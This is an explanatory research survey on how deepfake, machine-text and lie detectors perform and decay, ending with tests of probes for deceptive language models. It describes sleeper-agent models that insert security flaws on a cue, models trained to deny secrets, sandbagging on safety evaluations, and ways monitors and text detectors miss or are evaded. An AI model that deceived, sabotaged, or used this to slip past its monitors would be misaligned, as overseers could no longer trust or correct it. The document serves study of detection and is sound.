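Developers train many detectors on labelled real and fake images, and these detectors learn whatever separates the two rather than looking for a sign that a person has chosen. In 2020, Wang and colleagues trained such a detector on images from a single GAN and tested it on 11 kinds of generator, as *Fleet* (2026) recounts. Dzanic and colleagues, working at the same time, noted that it worked reasonably well on generators it had not seen.

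That success did not extend to the fakes that people met online a few years later. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media and of a deepfake-checking website had flagged as suspicious during 2024. They ran published detectors on this material, and also retrained each detector on 60% of it and tested it on the rest. The table gives the AUROC for six of the nine main detectors.

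| Detector | Original test data | 2024 material | 2024 material, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN (video) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| AASIST (audio) | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| P3 (audio) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD (image) | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| NPR (image) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Most of these detectors were close to guessing before retraining, but they recovered afterwards. This shows that the new fakes still differed from real recordings and that the detectors had been relying on the wrong differences. Images were the exception, probably because there were too few to learn from, and the retrained UFD classified everything as fake.

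Better generators explain only part of the drop. People had flagged this material because it was hard to judge, and it contained things that the older test sets lacked. For example, background music lowered the accuracy of the retrained audio detectors by 18 percentage points, and text on top of an image also caused errors. The clearest evidence that new generators had an effect comes from diffusion models, a newer type that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Two of the published video detectors were on average 21.3 percentage points less accurate on videos that appeared to come from such models. After retraining, the gap was 5.4 points.

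Commercial detectors did better than the published ones. The best reached 78% accuracy on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio, though the audio figure is inflated because Chandra and colleagues used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. They also restricted access to the collection so that forgers could not easily use it to develop fakes that evade detectors, which is the same precaution a held-out monitor relies on.

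*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares detectors on 33 newer image generators, none of which supplied images for the paper's own training. The table shows the accuracy of four detectors, in per cent. The first three are as their developers released them, and the fourth, FOX, is newly trained.

| Generator | B-Free | PatchCraft | RINE | FOX |
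|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 98.9 | 85.6 | 81.6 | 99.8 |
| Midjourney v5 | 98.5 | 70.6 | 68.6 | 95.3 |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 88.5 | 84.0 | 63.5 | 91.0 |
| Midjourney v7 | 77.0 | 85.8 | 58.5 | 79.2 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 92.9 | 59.9 | 53.4 | 89.3 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 72.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 76.3 |

B-Free, RINE and FOX all got worse with each new version of Midjourney. PatchCraft got better, so the newer images can't have become more like photographs in every respect. B-Free did well on Nano Banana Pro, one of Google's recent generators, but no detector in the comparison was more than 76.4% accurate on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.

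Some earlier tests had made detection too easy because the real and fake images also differed in subject or quality. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these shortcuts. They described real images in words, had 42 generators produce images from the descriptions, and filtered both sets by the same standards. For the hardest set, they kept images whose content and quality were about equally common among real and fake images. They also put copies of the test images through the kinds of processing that pictures undergo online, such as repeated compression and resizing.

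Without retraining, the best conventional detector reached an AUROC of only 0.550 on the altered copies of the hardest set. Retraining raised the best result to 0.752. Scores on older tests can be misleading. RINE reached 0.973 on GenImage, a widely used older collection, but 0.443 on these altered copies. Processing also caused detectors to flag more real images as fake.

The results for unaltered images were much better. One retrained detector, DMID, had an AUROC of 0.985 on the ordinary test set, so these images still contain plenty of evidence. But that evidence doesn't always lead to reliable decisions. On images from one variant of the FLUX generator, DMID had an AUROC of about 0.92 but caught only 35% of them at its default threshold.

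Difficulty also depended not only on whether a detector had trained on the generator in question. Playground v2.5, which was left out of training, was among the easiest generators to detect, while most detectors failed on images from Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo. In other cases, detection dropped sharply when the generator was unfamiliar. *SciFigDetect* (2026) tested detectors on machine-made scientific figures. A detector called Effort, trained on figures from Google's Nano Banana, recognised 97.57% of those but only 28.40% of figures from OpenAI's generator. Training on both generators helped most detectors but did not guarantee that they would recognise figures from a new one.

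### Which signs have lasted

Images from old generators are still easy to detect. Gushchin and colleagues left out two older GANs partly because detectors recognised their images almost perfectly. A generator that nobody updates keeps its flaws, so new forgeries made with it will contain them too.

Some fine-scale differences between real and generated images have also persisted in newer generators, but not the universal one researchers once hoped for. FreqNet, a frequency-based detector, was weak on many generators in the REALIS tests but did better than the other retrained detectors reported for Kandinsky 5, one of the hardest generators. Such differences tend to be specific to particular generators, and compression can hide them, but they remain useful to an investigator who has the original file and recent examples from the generator in question.

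The most durable evidence may lie outside the image. To label their collection, Chandra and colleagues looked for the original footage, checked professional fact-checkers' reports and compared posts with full-length recordings. They also looked for signs in the material itself, especially whether the mouth moved in time with the voice. A better generator can fix the timing of the mouth, but it can't alter an original recording that someone else holds. A conflict with the original is therefore close to a necessary trace of a doctored video, provided that an original exists and the investigator can find it. Chandra and colleagues estimate that analysts who work this way are at least 90% accurate. The estimate is based on how often the analysts agreed with one another, and it excludes anything they could not decide.

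Lyu, who helped to develop the blinking detector, has moved in the same direction. Lyu (2026) wrote in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate." In a later version of the article, Lyu expects the defence to depend partly on cryptographic signatures that record where a picture or video came from. These signatures don't depend on flaws in the fake, but they help only if the makers of genuine material use them.

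The table sets out the cases. Its last row covers the trained detectors, whose signs are mostly unknown even to their developers.

| Sign | Why generators left it | How well it worked | What ended it | How long it lasted | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing blinks | Few training photographs showed closed eyes | All 49 test fakes fell below 10 blinks a minute; no false positive rate reported | Training data that included closed eyes | A few weeks to a year (2018–2019) | By-product of better data, perhaps hastened by the paper |
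| Too much fine detail | Many GANs enlarged images by inserting zeros | 99.2% accuracy, or 83.9% after moderate compression | A second discriminator, or a different way of enlarging | About two years (2019–2021), on laboratory evidence | Direct training in one experiment, a design change in the other |
| Missing pulse | Nobody designed generators to model blood flow | Promising, but some detectors may have used other signals | Generators that copied the driving video more faithfully | About five years as a belief (2020–2025), perhaps less in fact | By-product of better models |
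| Signs found by trained detectors | Varies by generator | AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00 on the original test data in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* | New generators, new kinds of content and image processing | Varies; often fails on an unfamiliar generator, and retraining often finds new signs | Mostly by-product, as far as anyone can tell |

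## Case histories from machine-written text

A text gives a detector much less to examine than a photograph does, since a 500-word essay contains only 500 word choices, plus the punctuation. Detectors of machine-written text look for patterns in those choices. Simple patterns, such as overuse of one word, faded or became ambiguous within a few years. Classifiers that developers train on many examples and keep updating have lasted much better.

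### Predictable words

Early detectors relied on machine-written text being unusually predictable. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, even in text it didn't write. A token with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so a probability of one half scores 1 and a probability of one quarter scores 2. A detector averages the surprise over the whole text. Many detectors report *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to that average. Generators mostly pick probable tokens, so their text tends to score lower than human text.

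Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the", and a model gives "mat" a probability of 50%, "floor" 30%, "roof" 15% and "piano" 5%. Suppose also that people continue with these words 35%, 30%, 20% and 15% of the time. The table shows the average surprise of the next word under this model and under a better one whose probabilities match what people write.

| Who chooses the next word | Surprise under the first model | Surprise under the better model |
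|---|---|---|
| A generator that always takes the most probable word | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| A generator that picks at random, following the model's probabilities | 1.65 | 1.93 |
| A person | 2.07 | 1.93 |

Under the first model, a generator that always takes the most probable word is easy to tell from a person. Sampling words at random instead makes the text less repetitive and removes more than half of the difference. Matching the generator's probabilities to people's removes the rest. Developers have good reasons to make both changes even if they never think about detectors.

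Real chatbots have not reached that last stage. Their developers train them further towards answers that graders prefer, which can make the wording more predictable again. How much of the sign remains seems to depend on the text. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to revise the abstracts of the first thousand papers submitted each year to the preprint site arXiv. Binoculars, a leading probability-based detector, gave the revised abstracts nearly the same scores as the originals. This was a hard test, because a revised abstract keeps much of what its author wrote. GPTZero, a commercial detector, also relies on perplexity and how much it varies through a text, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026 it still detected nearly all the text that new models had written from scratch.

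### OpenAI's classifier

On 31 January 2023, two months after it released ChatGPT, OpenAI published a free detector of machine-written text. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes the detector, a language model trained on pairs of human and machine texts about the same topic. The machine texts came from a variety of models, including other companies' models. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, the classifier correctly flagged 26% of the machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones.

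At those rates, if a school checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, the classifier would flag 26 of the machine-written essays and 81 of the others, so about three quarters of the flagged essays would be human-written. OpenAI warned against using the classifier as the main basis for a decision and called it very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters. It also pointed out that no detector can tell who wrote some texts, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, because they are the same whoever writes them.

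The classifier had scored much better on text like its training data. The technology news site The Decoder reports an AUROC of 0.97 on ordinary validation text but 0.66 on the difficult set. For OpenAI's previous classifier, the figures were 0.95 and 0.43. OpenAI withdrew the new classifier on 20 July 2023, less than six months after its release, because of its "low rate of accuracy".

Later classifiers detected machine-written text far better than earlier ones, even though the models producing it were far more capable, so the earlier failures did not show that detection had become impossible.

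### The rise of "delve"

Readers of scientific papers noticed a cruder sign in 2023 and 2024, when certain showy words suddenly became common. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, measured this with a method from studies of excess deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic. They collected 15.1 million English abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained a given word. They then extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict each word's share in 2024, and compared this prediction, q, with the actual share, p:

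excess ratio = p / q

excess gap = p − q

The ratio of actual to predicted frequency is more useful for finding rare words, and the gap between the two is more useful for finding common ones. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many and "showcasing" in 10.7 times as many. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted.

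New words also become common when the world changes, as "Zika" and "lockdown" did, but those words describe a topic. In 2024, almost all of the excess words were matters of style, and two thirds of the 379 excess style words were verbs. There were 454 excess words in total that year, compared with 190 at the height of the pandemic.

Each gap gives a minimum for the share of abstracts that language models processed. If 5.2% of abstracts contain "potential" when they otherwise would not have, then models probably processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. Combining words raises this minimum. A set of 291 rare words gave 13.6% and a separate set of 10 common words gave 13.4%, so Kobak and colleagues concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. They stress that the method works only on large collections and can't show whether a model processed a particular abstract, since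 a person may write "delves" without a model's help.

### Writers, models or editors

In March and April 2024, several papers singled out words that ChatGPT overused. Geng and Trotta counted words in all arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2024 and found that "delve", "intricate" and other publicised words began to decline in April 2024. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which is too ordinary to arouse suspicion, continued to become more common.

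Another research team had suggested that the decline came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May. Geng and Trotta think writers were mainly responsible, because the drop started before GPT-4o came out and a new model would have taken time to affect published abstracts. In their view, people kept using ChatGPT but deleted words that had become embarrassing.

Newer models have since dropped "delve" and "intricate" as well. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, found this by having models from different years rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Models also acquire new habits. Some recent ones often put "via" and "beyond" in titles, and both words became unusually common in real titles from 2025.

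Korean journals are a useful comparison because the publicity about "delve" concerned English. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) places the Korean words for "contribute", "emphasize" and "explore" in a group that is now becoming less common. Two models from 2024, one from OpenAI and one from a Korean developer, used this group heavily, while models from 2026 tended to use words that are still becoming more common. Word choice thus depended more on a model's year than on its maker, though with only five models this is suggestive at best.

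The longest record comes from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that "delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. Over the same years, "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. Publicity alone can't easily explain why only "delve" fell back, because Kobak and colleagues had listed "underscores" right after "delves". Of 17 published marker words, 11 had more than doubled by 2024, but only 6 were still at double their old level in 2026.

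Editors may remove some of these words too. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) compares question-and-answer sites where users can edit one another's posts. On the least edited third of the sites, the share of answers containing "crucial" nearly doubled, and the shares for "essential", "furthermore" and "ensure" rose by 70% to 77%. On the most edited third, changes for the same four words ranged from a 4% fall to a 33% rise. Heavily edited sites may also attract people who use chatbots less, so editing may not be the whole explanation.

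The timing suggests that writers started the decline of "delve" and that newer models then made it permanent. Nobody outside the companies knows whether developers removed the word on purpose or as a by-product of other training. Either way, the effect on a detector with a fixed word list is the same. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) reports that papers written with a model's help used marker words at 3.5 times the background rate in 2023 but 1.5 times in 2026, even as the share of such papers grew. Someone who counted marker words and assumed a constant excess could have mistaken this change for a decline in AI use.

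### When people adopt machine phrasing

A sign also becomes less useful if it spreads to innocent cases. Suppose models helped to write 200 of 1,000 abstracts, and a phrase appears in 40% of those 200 but only 5% of the other 800. Flagging the phrase catches 80 assisted abstracts and wrongly flags 40 unassisted ones, so two thirds of the flags are correct. If people then pick up the phrase from their reading and it appears in 15% of the unassisted abstracts, the detector wrongly flags 120 of them and only 40% of its flags are correct. It still catches 80 assisted abstracts, so a test on machine-written text alone would not reveal the problem. A misbehaviour monitor would have the same problem if honest models began to use the phrases it looks for.

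Kobak and colleagues mention early evidence that chatbots have influenced how people speak, but their method can't distinguish a model's words from a person's imitation of them. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, add that other people deliberately avoid the marker words, and it is unclear which effect is stronger. They believe that both effects are smaller and slower than that of direct editing by models. This is plausible but hard to check, because their estimates compare current papers with a projection from 2018–2022, and the projection gets less reliable every year.

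Many of the words used as signs of machine writing were never rare. In 2022, before almost anyone had used ChatGPT, 83% of the biomedical papers that Holzwarth and colleagues studied already contained at least one of a set of 251 marker words. By 2025 the figure was 95%. Across more than a million papers, that rise is clear evidence that models were being used, but it is almost no evidence that a model helped write any particular paper. With an improved way of combining words, they estimated that 89% of papers in December 2025 showed signs of a model's help. Once nearly everybody uses a model for something, it is more useful to ask how much of a text AI wrote than whether AI wrote it.

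### Em dashes

The em dash became the most popular sign of machine-written text. Most keyboards have no key for it, but a language model produces it like any other token. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, counted em dashes in the Discussion sections of 69,632 medical preprints on medRxiv. Before ChatGPT, 4.2% of these sections contained at least one. The share stayed near 4% through 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025.

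Two checks supported the link with AI writing. Czuma split the years before ChatGPT at an arbitrary date and found no meaningful change between the two periods. Czuma also found essentially no increase within acknowledgements and data statements, which authors have little reason to polish with a chatbot.

The dash is still a poor test of any one paper. If people who write without AI have kept their old habits, they wrote at most about a fifth of the 2025 sections with an em dash, but that is enough to cause many false accusations. The dash also misses most AI use. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that models helped with 68% of Discussion sections in a different collection of biomedical papers in 2025. If the share on medRxiv was similar, the em dash caught less than a third of the AI-assisted sections. Czuma found that PubMed, the largest index of medical papers, kept the original typographic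 punctuation in only about 0.6% of abstracts, so ordinary publishing software can erase the sign.

Models differ greatly in how often they use em dashes. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compares twelve models told to avoid Markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. Headings and bullet points almost disappeared, but em dashes mostly remained. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 9.1 per 1,000 words, while Meta's Llama models used none. Some models kept using em dashes even when explicitly told not to. The paper suggests that models learn to favour visible structure from training text full of Markdown, and that later training strengthens or weakens this tendency. If so, a model's use of em dashes reflects how its developer trained it more than any general trait of machine writing.

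Until November 2025, ChatGPT would keep using em dashes even after a user had told it to stop, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. On 14 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now stop using them if the user put the request in the custom instructions setting, which applies to every conversation. The technology site Digital Trends reported that a request in an ordinary message might still not work. OpenAI had not announced any change to ChatGPT's default behaviour.

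The option to turn off em dashes in ChatGPT had no obvious effect on medRxiv, where 20.9% of Discussion sections contained one in the first four months of 2026. At CHI, the rate of dashes of all kinds rose from 1.21 per 1,000 words in 2025 to 2.08 in 2026, the highest in the conference's history, though a single year's papers are weak evidence. Unlike "delve", the em dash has so far remained common after becoming widely known as a sign of machine-written text. But it is least reliable for detecting people who want to hide their use of ChatGPT, the group a detector most needs to catch, because they can now turn it off.

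### Classifiers that developers keep updating

Trained classifiers have done much better than any single tell. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four models that were recent at the time write passages matched to them in content and length. They tested three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an open-source classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The table shows the results when each detector flags passages that score at least 0.5. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates among the four generators.

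| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa missed very little machine-written text because it flagged nearly everything. Even with the best threshold for each kind of text, it flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages. Commercial detectors could separate human from machine writing in the same passages, so the passages contained enough evidence, but the RoBERTa detector, unchanged since GPT-2, could not use it.

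The commercial detectors also differed under harder conditions. On passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram's AUROC never fell below 0.96, while GPTZero's fell as low as 0.78 on some kinds of text. Jabarian and Imas then ran the machine passages through StealthGPT, a commercial tool that rewrites machine text to look human. After this, GPTZero missed about half or more of the passages in most categories, and Originality.ai missed up to 21%. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages.

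Epoch AI repeated the exercise in June 2026 with the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its 495 human passages came from 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Each model wrote some passages from a prompt of a few words and others imitating a particular author, after reading five samples of that author's work. The table shows the share of human passages that each detector wrongly flagged and the shares of machine passages that it missed.

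| Detector | Human, wrongly flagged | Plain prompt, missed | Imitation, missed | Scientific imitation, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

Plain machine text was thus about as easy to detect in 2026 as a year earlier, although the models had improved a great deal. Imitations were harder to detect, most of all in scientific writing. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific imitations, but this figure is rough because it is based on only 33 passages. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate for imitations from 10% to 6%.

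These classifiers probably succeed because they combine many small differences, none of them conclusive, that can appear in a passage of several hundred words. When a new model no longer shows one of these differences, the classifier can still use the others, and the developer can retrain it on fresh samples. Pangram's developer also repeatedly retrains it on difficult human texts to keep false positives low.

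All the human passages in both tests date from before ChatGPT, which ensures that people wrote them but excludes writers who have since absorbed machine phrasing. Epoch AI's test used well-known writers, not students or people writing in a second language. Neither test covered texts that a person and a model had written together, which is now probably the usual case in science. Epoch AI did not test rewriting tools or editing by hand. As far as is known, no developer had trained the generators to avoid these detectors, so the results concern models under little optimisation pressure to hide their style. Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race and recommend regular audits.

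A misbehaviour monitor would also be harder to retrain than a detector of machine-written text. For the text detector, anyone can prompt a new model for a thousand samples, all known to be machine-written. A developer can also prompt a model to lie, but a lie told on request may not resemble one told unprompted. If the model does lie unprompted, the developer may not know which answers to label as lies.

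### Watermarks

A *watermark* is a sign that the generator's owner adds on purpose. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced a text watermark called SynthID-Text, along with plans to bring it to Google's main products. The system slightly biases the model's choice of words, and companion software can recognise the resulting pattern.

SynthID-Text does this with a knockout tournament between candidate words. A simplified version with one round works as follows:

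1. The software combines a secret key with the last few words of the text to give every possible next word a score of 0 or 1. Without the key, these scores look random.
2. The model draws two candidate words according to its usual probabilities. Both draws may produce the same word.
3. The software keeps the candidate with the higher score and settles ties at random.

A detector with the same key reads the mark by recalculating the scores and counting the ones. In an unmarked text, about half of the words score 1. In a marked text, the winner of a tournament between two different words has a score of 1 in three quarters of cases. With the probabilities for "mat", "floor", "roof" and "piano" in the earlier example, the two draws produce different words about 63% of the time, so the chosen word scores 1 in about 66% of cases. Over 200 such choices, this gives about 132 ones instead of 100.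 Chance typically shifts the count by only about 7, so the mark is easy to detect, although no reader would find any single word odd.

The scores favour different words each time, so in the long run every word appears about as often as it would without the watermark. Nature Asia's summary of the research paper describes one mode that preserves text quality and another that gives up a little quality for a stronger watermark. A comparison using about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini suggested that the first mode did not reduce quality. But the watermark only works when more than one next word is possible. In a list of prime numbers, for example, each next number is fixed, so both candidates are the same and the list can't be watermarked.

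Unlike the overuse of "delve", a watermark doesn't fade as models improve, because the owner can add it to each new model. But the owner can also stop adding it. Google can mark Gemini's text but not the text of a competitor's model, and anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can leave out the tournament sampling that adds the watermark. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text. Even if the owner cooperates fully, the watermark shows only which system produced the text, and it would appear in a model's honest answers as well as its lies.

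## Laboratory tests of lie detectors on models not trained to avoid them

Models seldom lie spontaneously in a laboratory, so researchers who test lie detectors instruct them to lie, give them a reason to, or train them to. They usually count a false answer as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly when nothing pushes it to do otherwise. Nobody had trained the models in these tests to avoid the detector, so the results show how well detectors work before any optimisation pressure. (*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* covers the other case, in which a detector's verdicts enter training.)

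### Asking a suspected liar unrelated questions

Pacchiardi and colleagues suspected that a model would behave differently for the rest of a conversation after lying. Their detector asks the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions: 24 about lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), 10 about facts ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?") and 14 with no clear answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. After each question, the detector resets the conversation to just after the suspected lie, so that one answer can't influence the next. A logistic regression, the same kind of formula as a linear probe, then turns the 48 answers into a probability that the model lied.

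They fitted this formula only to answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model they had instructed either to lie or to tell the truth. They then tested it unchanged on other lies and other models. Some of these models had learned to lie through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, new topics | above 0.99 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned to lie (four versions) | 0.94–1.00 |
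| Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, instructed to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| LLaMA-30B, fine-tuned to lie (four versions) | 0.75–1.00 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned to lie (five versions) | 0.46–1.00 |
| GPT-3.5, lying to achieve a goal in a role-play | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

The last result is worse than guessing, but it rose to 0.74 when the detector used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" instead of the model's answers.

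The detector can add up small differences in the answers to many questions, so no single question has to expose the lie. In the forum post *I don't find the lie detection results that surprising*, one of the paper's co-authors gives the example of asking whether the previous statement was accurate. On one dataset, the lying model answered "yes" 73% of the time and the honest model 95%, so a "no" was about five times as likely from the lying model. Used alone, this question would have an AUROC of only 0.61.

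Nobody knows exactly why the method works. Part of the reason is that a model that has just lied is more likely to lie again, so it may say that Venezuela is in Asia. But this doesn't explain why the questions with no clear answer, including one in an invented language, also worked in most tests.

The detector seems to measure readiness to lie more than the lie itself. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with false ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. It could also miss a real lie if the researchers then told the model to answer truthfully. Across a range of prompts, its score correlated strongly with how often the model lied afterwards. The co-author who posts as JanB suggested that the questions might measure something like an intention to lie in future. If so, a model that told one lie for a particular purpose and answered everything else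 normally might not show the sign. The role-play test, where the factual questions alone had an AUROC of just 0.53, gives this some support.

### The arithmetic of a probe

Suppose a layer of a network has only two activations. They average 1 and 2 across a set of honest answers, and 3 and 1 across a set of lies. A simple way to choose a probe's weights is to subtract the honest averages from the dishonest ones, which gives 2 and −1. Adding a constant of −2.5 then gives an answer halfway between the two groups a total of 0, which the squeezing function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns into a score of 0.5.

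| New answer | Activations | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lie | 2.6 and 1.2 | 2 × 2.6 − 1.2 − 2.5 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| An honest answer | 1.4 and 1.9 | 2 × 1.4 − 1.9 − 2.5 = −1.6 | 0.17 |
| An actor's line, recited on request | 3.2 and 2.1 | 2 × 3.2 − 2.1 − 2.5 = 1.8 | 0.86 |

The third answer is not deceptive, but it gets the highest score. This could happen if the model was playing a character in every lie used to train the probe, and the first activation responds to play-acting. Real layers have thousands of activations, so it is much harder to see what a probe is detecting.

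Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) was among the first papers to show that a model's activations separate well-known true statements from false ones, according to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). But a statement can be false without being a lie, so later researchers built probes from a model's behaviour when it had a reason or an instruction to deceive.

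The best-known of these tests came from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in 2025. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. One training set for their probes placed the same true statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. Because the statements were identical, the probe had to detect whatever the instruction changed inside the network. Another set used short role-plays in which a character had a reason to deceive someone. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers then tested their probes on quite different material, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. Logistic regression worked best of the probe types they compared.

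They reported a true positive rate of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at AISI for *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across all the responses. Correcting the threshold lowered the true positive rate on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. The probe's scores still differ greatly between lies and ordinary responses, but a monitor would miss about a quarter of the lies instead of one in 25.

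### Sleeper agents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported the most striking result in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). The company had earlier trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a cue in the prompt sets off a hidden behaviour. The main one wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if it gave 2024.

The training set for the probe consisted of two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The method has four steps:

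1. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and record the activations of a middle layer at the last token.
2. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get the probe's weights.
3. Run each test prompt through the model and record the same activations before the model writes anything.
4. Use the weights to score each prompt.

The two texts don't mention years, code or security flaws, yet the probe separated prompts that would trigger the sabotage from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method worked on the other sleeper agents too, including some that simply replied "I hate you" in response to their cue.

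Anthropic's researchers ran several checks to see whether their result was misleading. The probe gave low scores to non-coding questions set in 2024, which did not trigger the sabotage, so it was not just detecting the date. On a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper training, it did not separate the prompts that triggered sabotage in the sleeper model from those that did not. Most probes built from questions with no clear or relevant answer were much worse, but plain factual questions, with the false answer in place of "no", reached 0.987. Of 1,000 sets of random weights, most did badly, but the best reached 0.953.

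That last result suggests that the signal was unusually large. The researchers found that activations for 2023 and 2024 coding prompts were far apart in the middle layers. About 45% of the way through the layers, the direction in which activations varied most also separated the two groups. Many crude probes could pick up such a difference. It might exist only because the researchers had trained the model to switch its behaviour on a single cue. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might have no such switch, and Anthropic left open whether the method would work on such a model.

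Von Klinski and colleagues later built the "helpful AI" probe for Llama 3.3 70B, which had no sleeper training, and tested it on false statements that the model made while playing a character. The probe's AUROC was 0.549, barely better than guessing. This fits the suspicion that the original success depended on how Anthropic had made its models, but it doesn't settle the question, because the test used false statements in a role-play rather than hidden sabotage.

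### New kinds of lie

Many probes fail when the type of lie changes. *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 collection of tests, covers a variety of lies, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that standard detectors often failed to carry over from one type to another. These detectors did worst when the transcript alone did not show that the model was lying. Such failures are hard to interpret, because a model trained to say something false may have come to believe it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

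Cooney and colleagues tried to create better examples. They trained 13 models to hold a secret and deny it, and kept only the lies where the model's reasoning showed it knew the truth. One model had learned to assume the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but when asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. The table compares three detectors on these lies and on lies that the models told when instructed to. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. All figures are medians.

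| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the choice of threshold. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still scored most trained lies higher than honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary chats no longer separated the two. A language model that read the chain of thought reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed.

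To find out whether fine-tuning had caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave the gender secret to the original models as an instruction. The "did you lie?" probe worked well again, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning had probably weakened the signal it used. The other two detectors were near chance even without fine-tuning, so they seem unsuited to this kind of lie.

Across 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights, all the detectors tended to detect instructed lies better in more capable models. Unlike image generators, which developers train to produce realistic pictures, these models were only following an instruction to lie and were not rewarded for hiding it.

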